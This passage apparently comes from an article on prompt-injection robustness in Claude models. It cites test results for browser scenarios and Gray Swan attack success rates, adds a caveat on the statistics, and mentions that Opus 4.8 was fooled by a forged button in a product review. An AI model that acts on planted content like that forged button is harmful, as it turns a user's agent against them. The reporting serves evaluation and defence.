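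Anthropic's results have since improved. According to The Decoder's *Opus 5 may have solved browser-based prompt injection*, no attack succeeded against Claude Opus 5 in 129 browser scenarios. In a broader test by Gray Swan, the attack success rate after 15 attempts was 2.0%, down from 5.5% for Opus 4.8. If each browser scenario counts as one trial, zero successes in 129 would still be compatible with a true rate of about 2%.

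A model that does well on such tests may still be fooled by forged records or false evidence. Opus 4.8 did fairly well in Gray Swan's test but was still fooled by the forged button in a product review.
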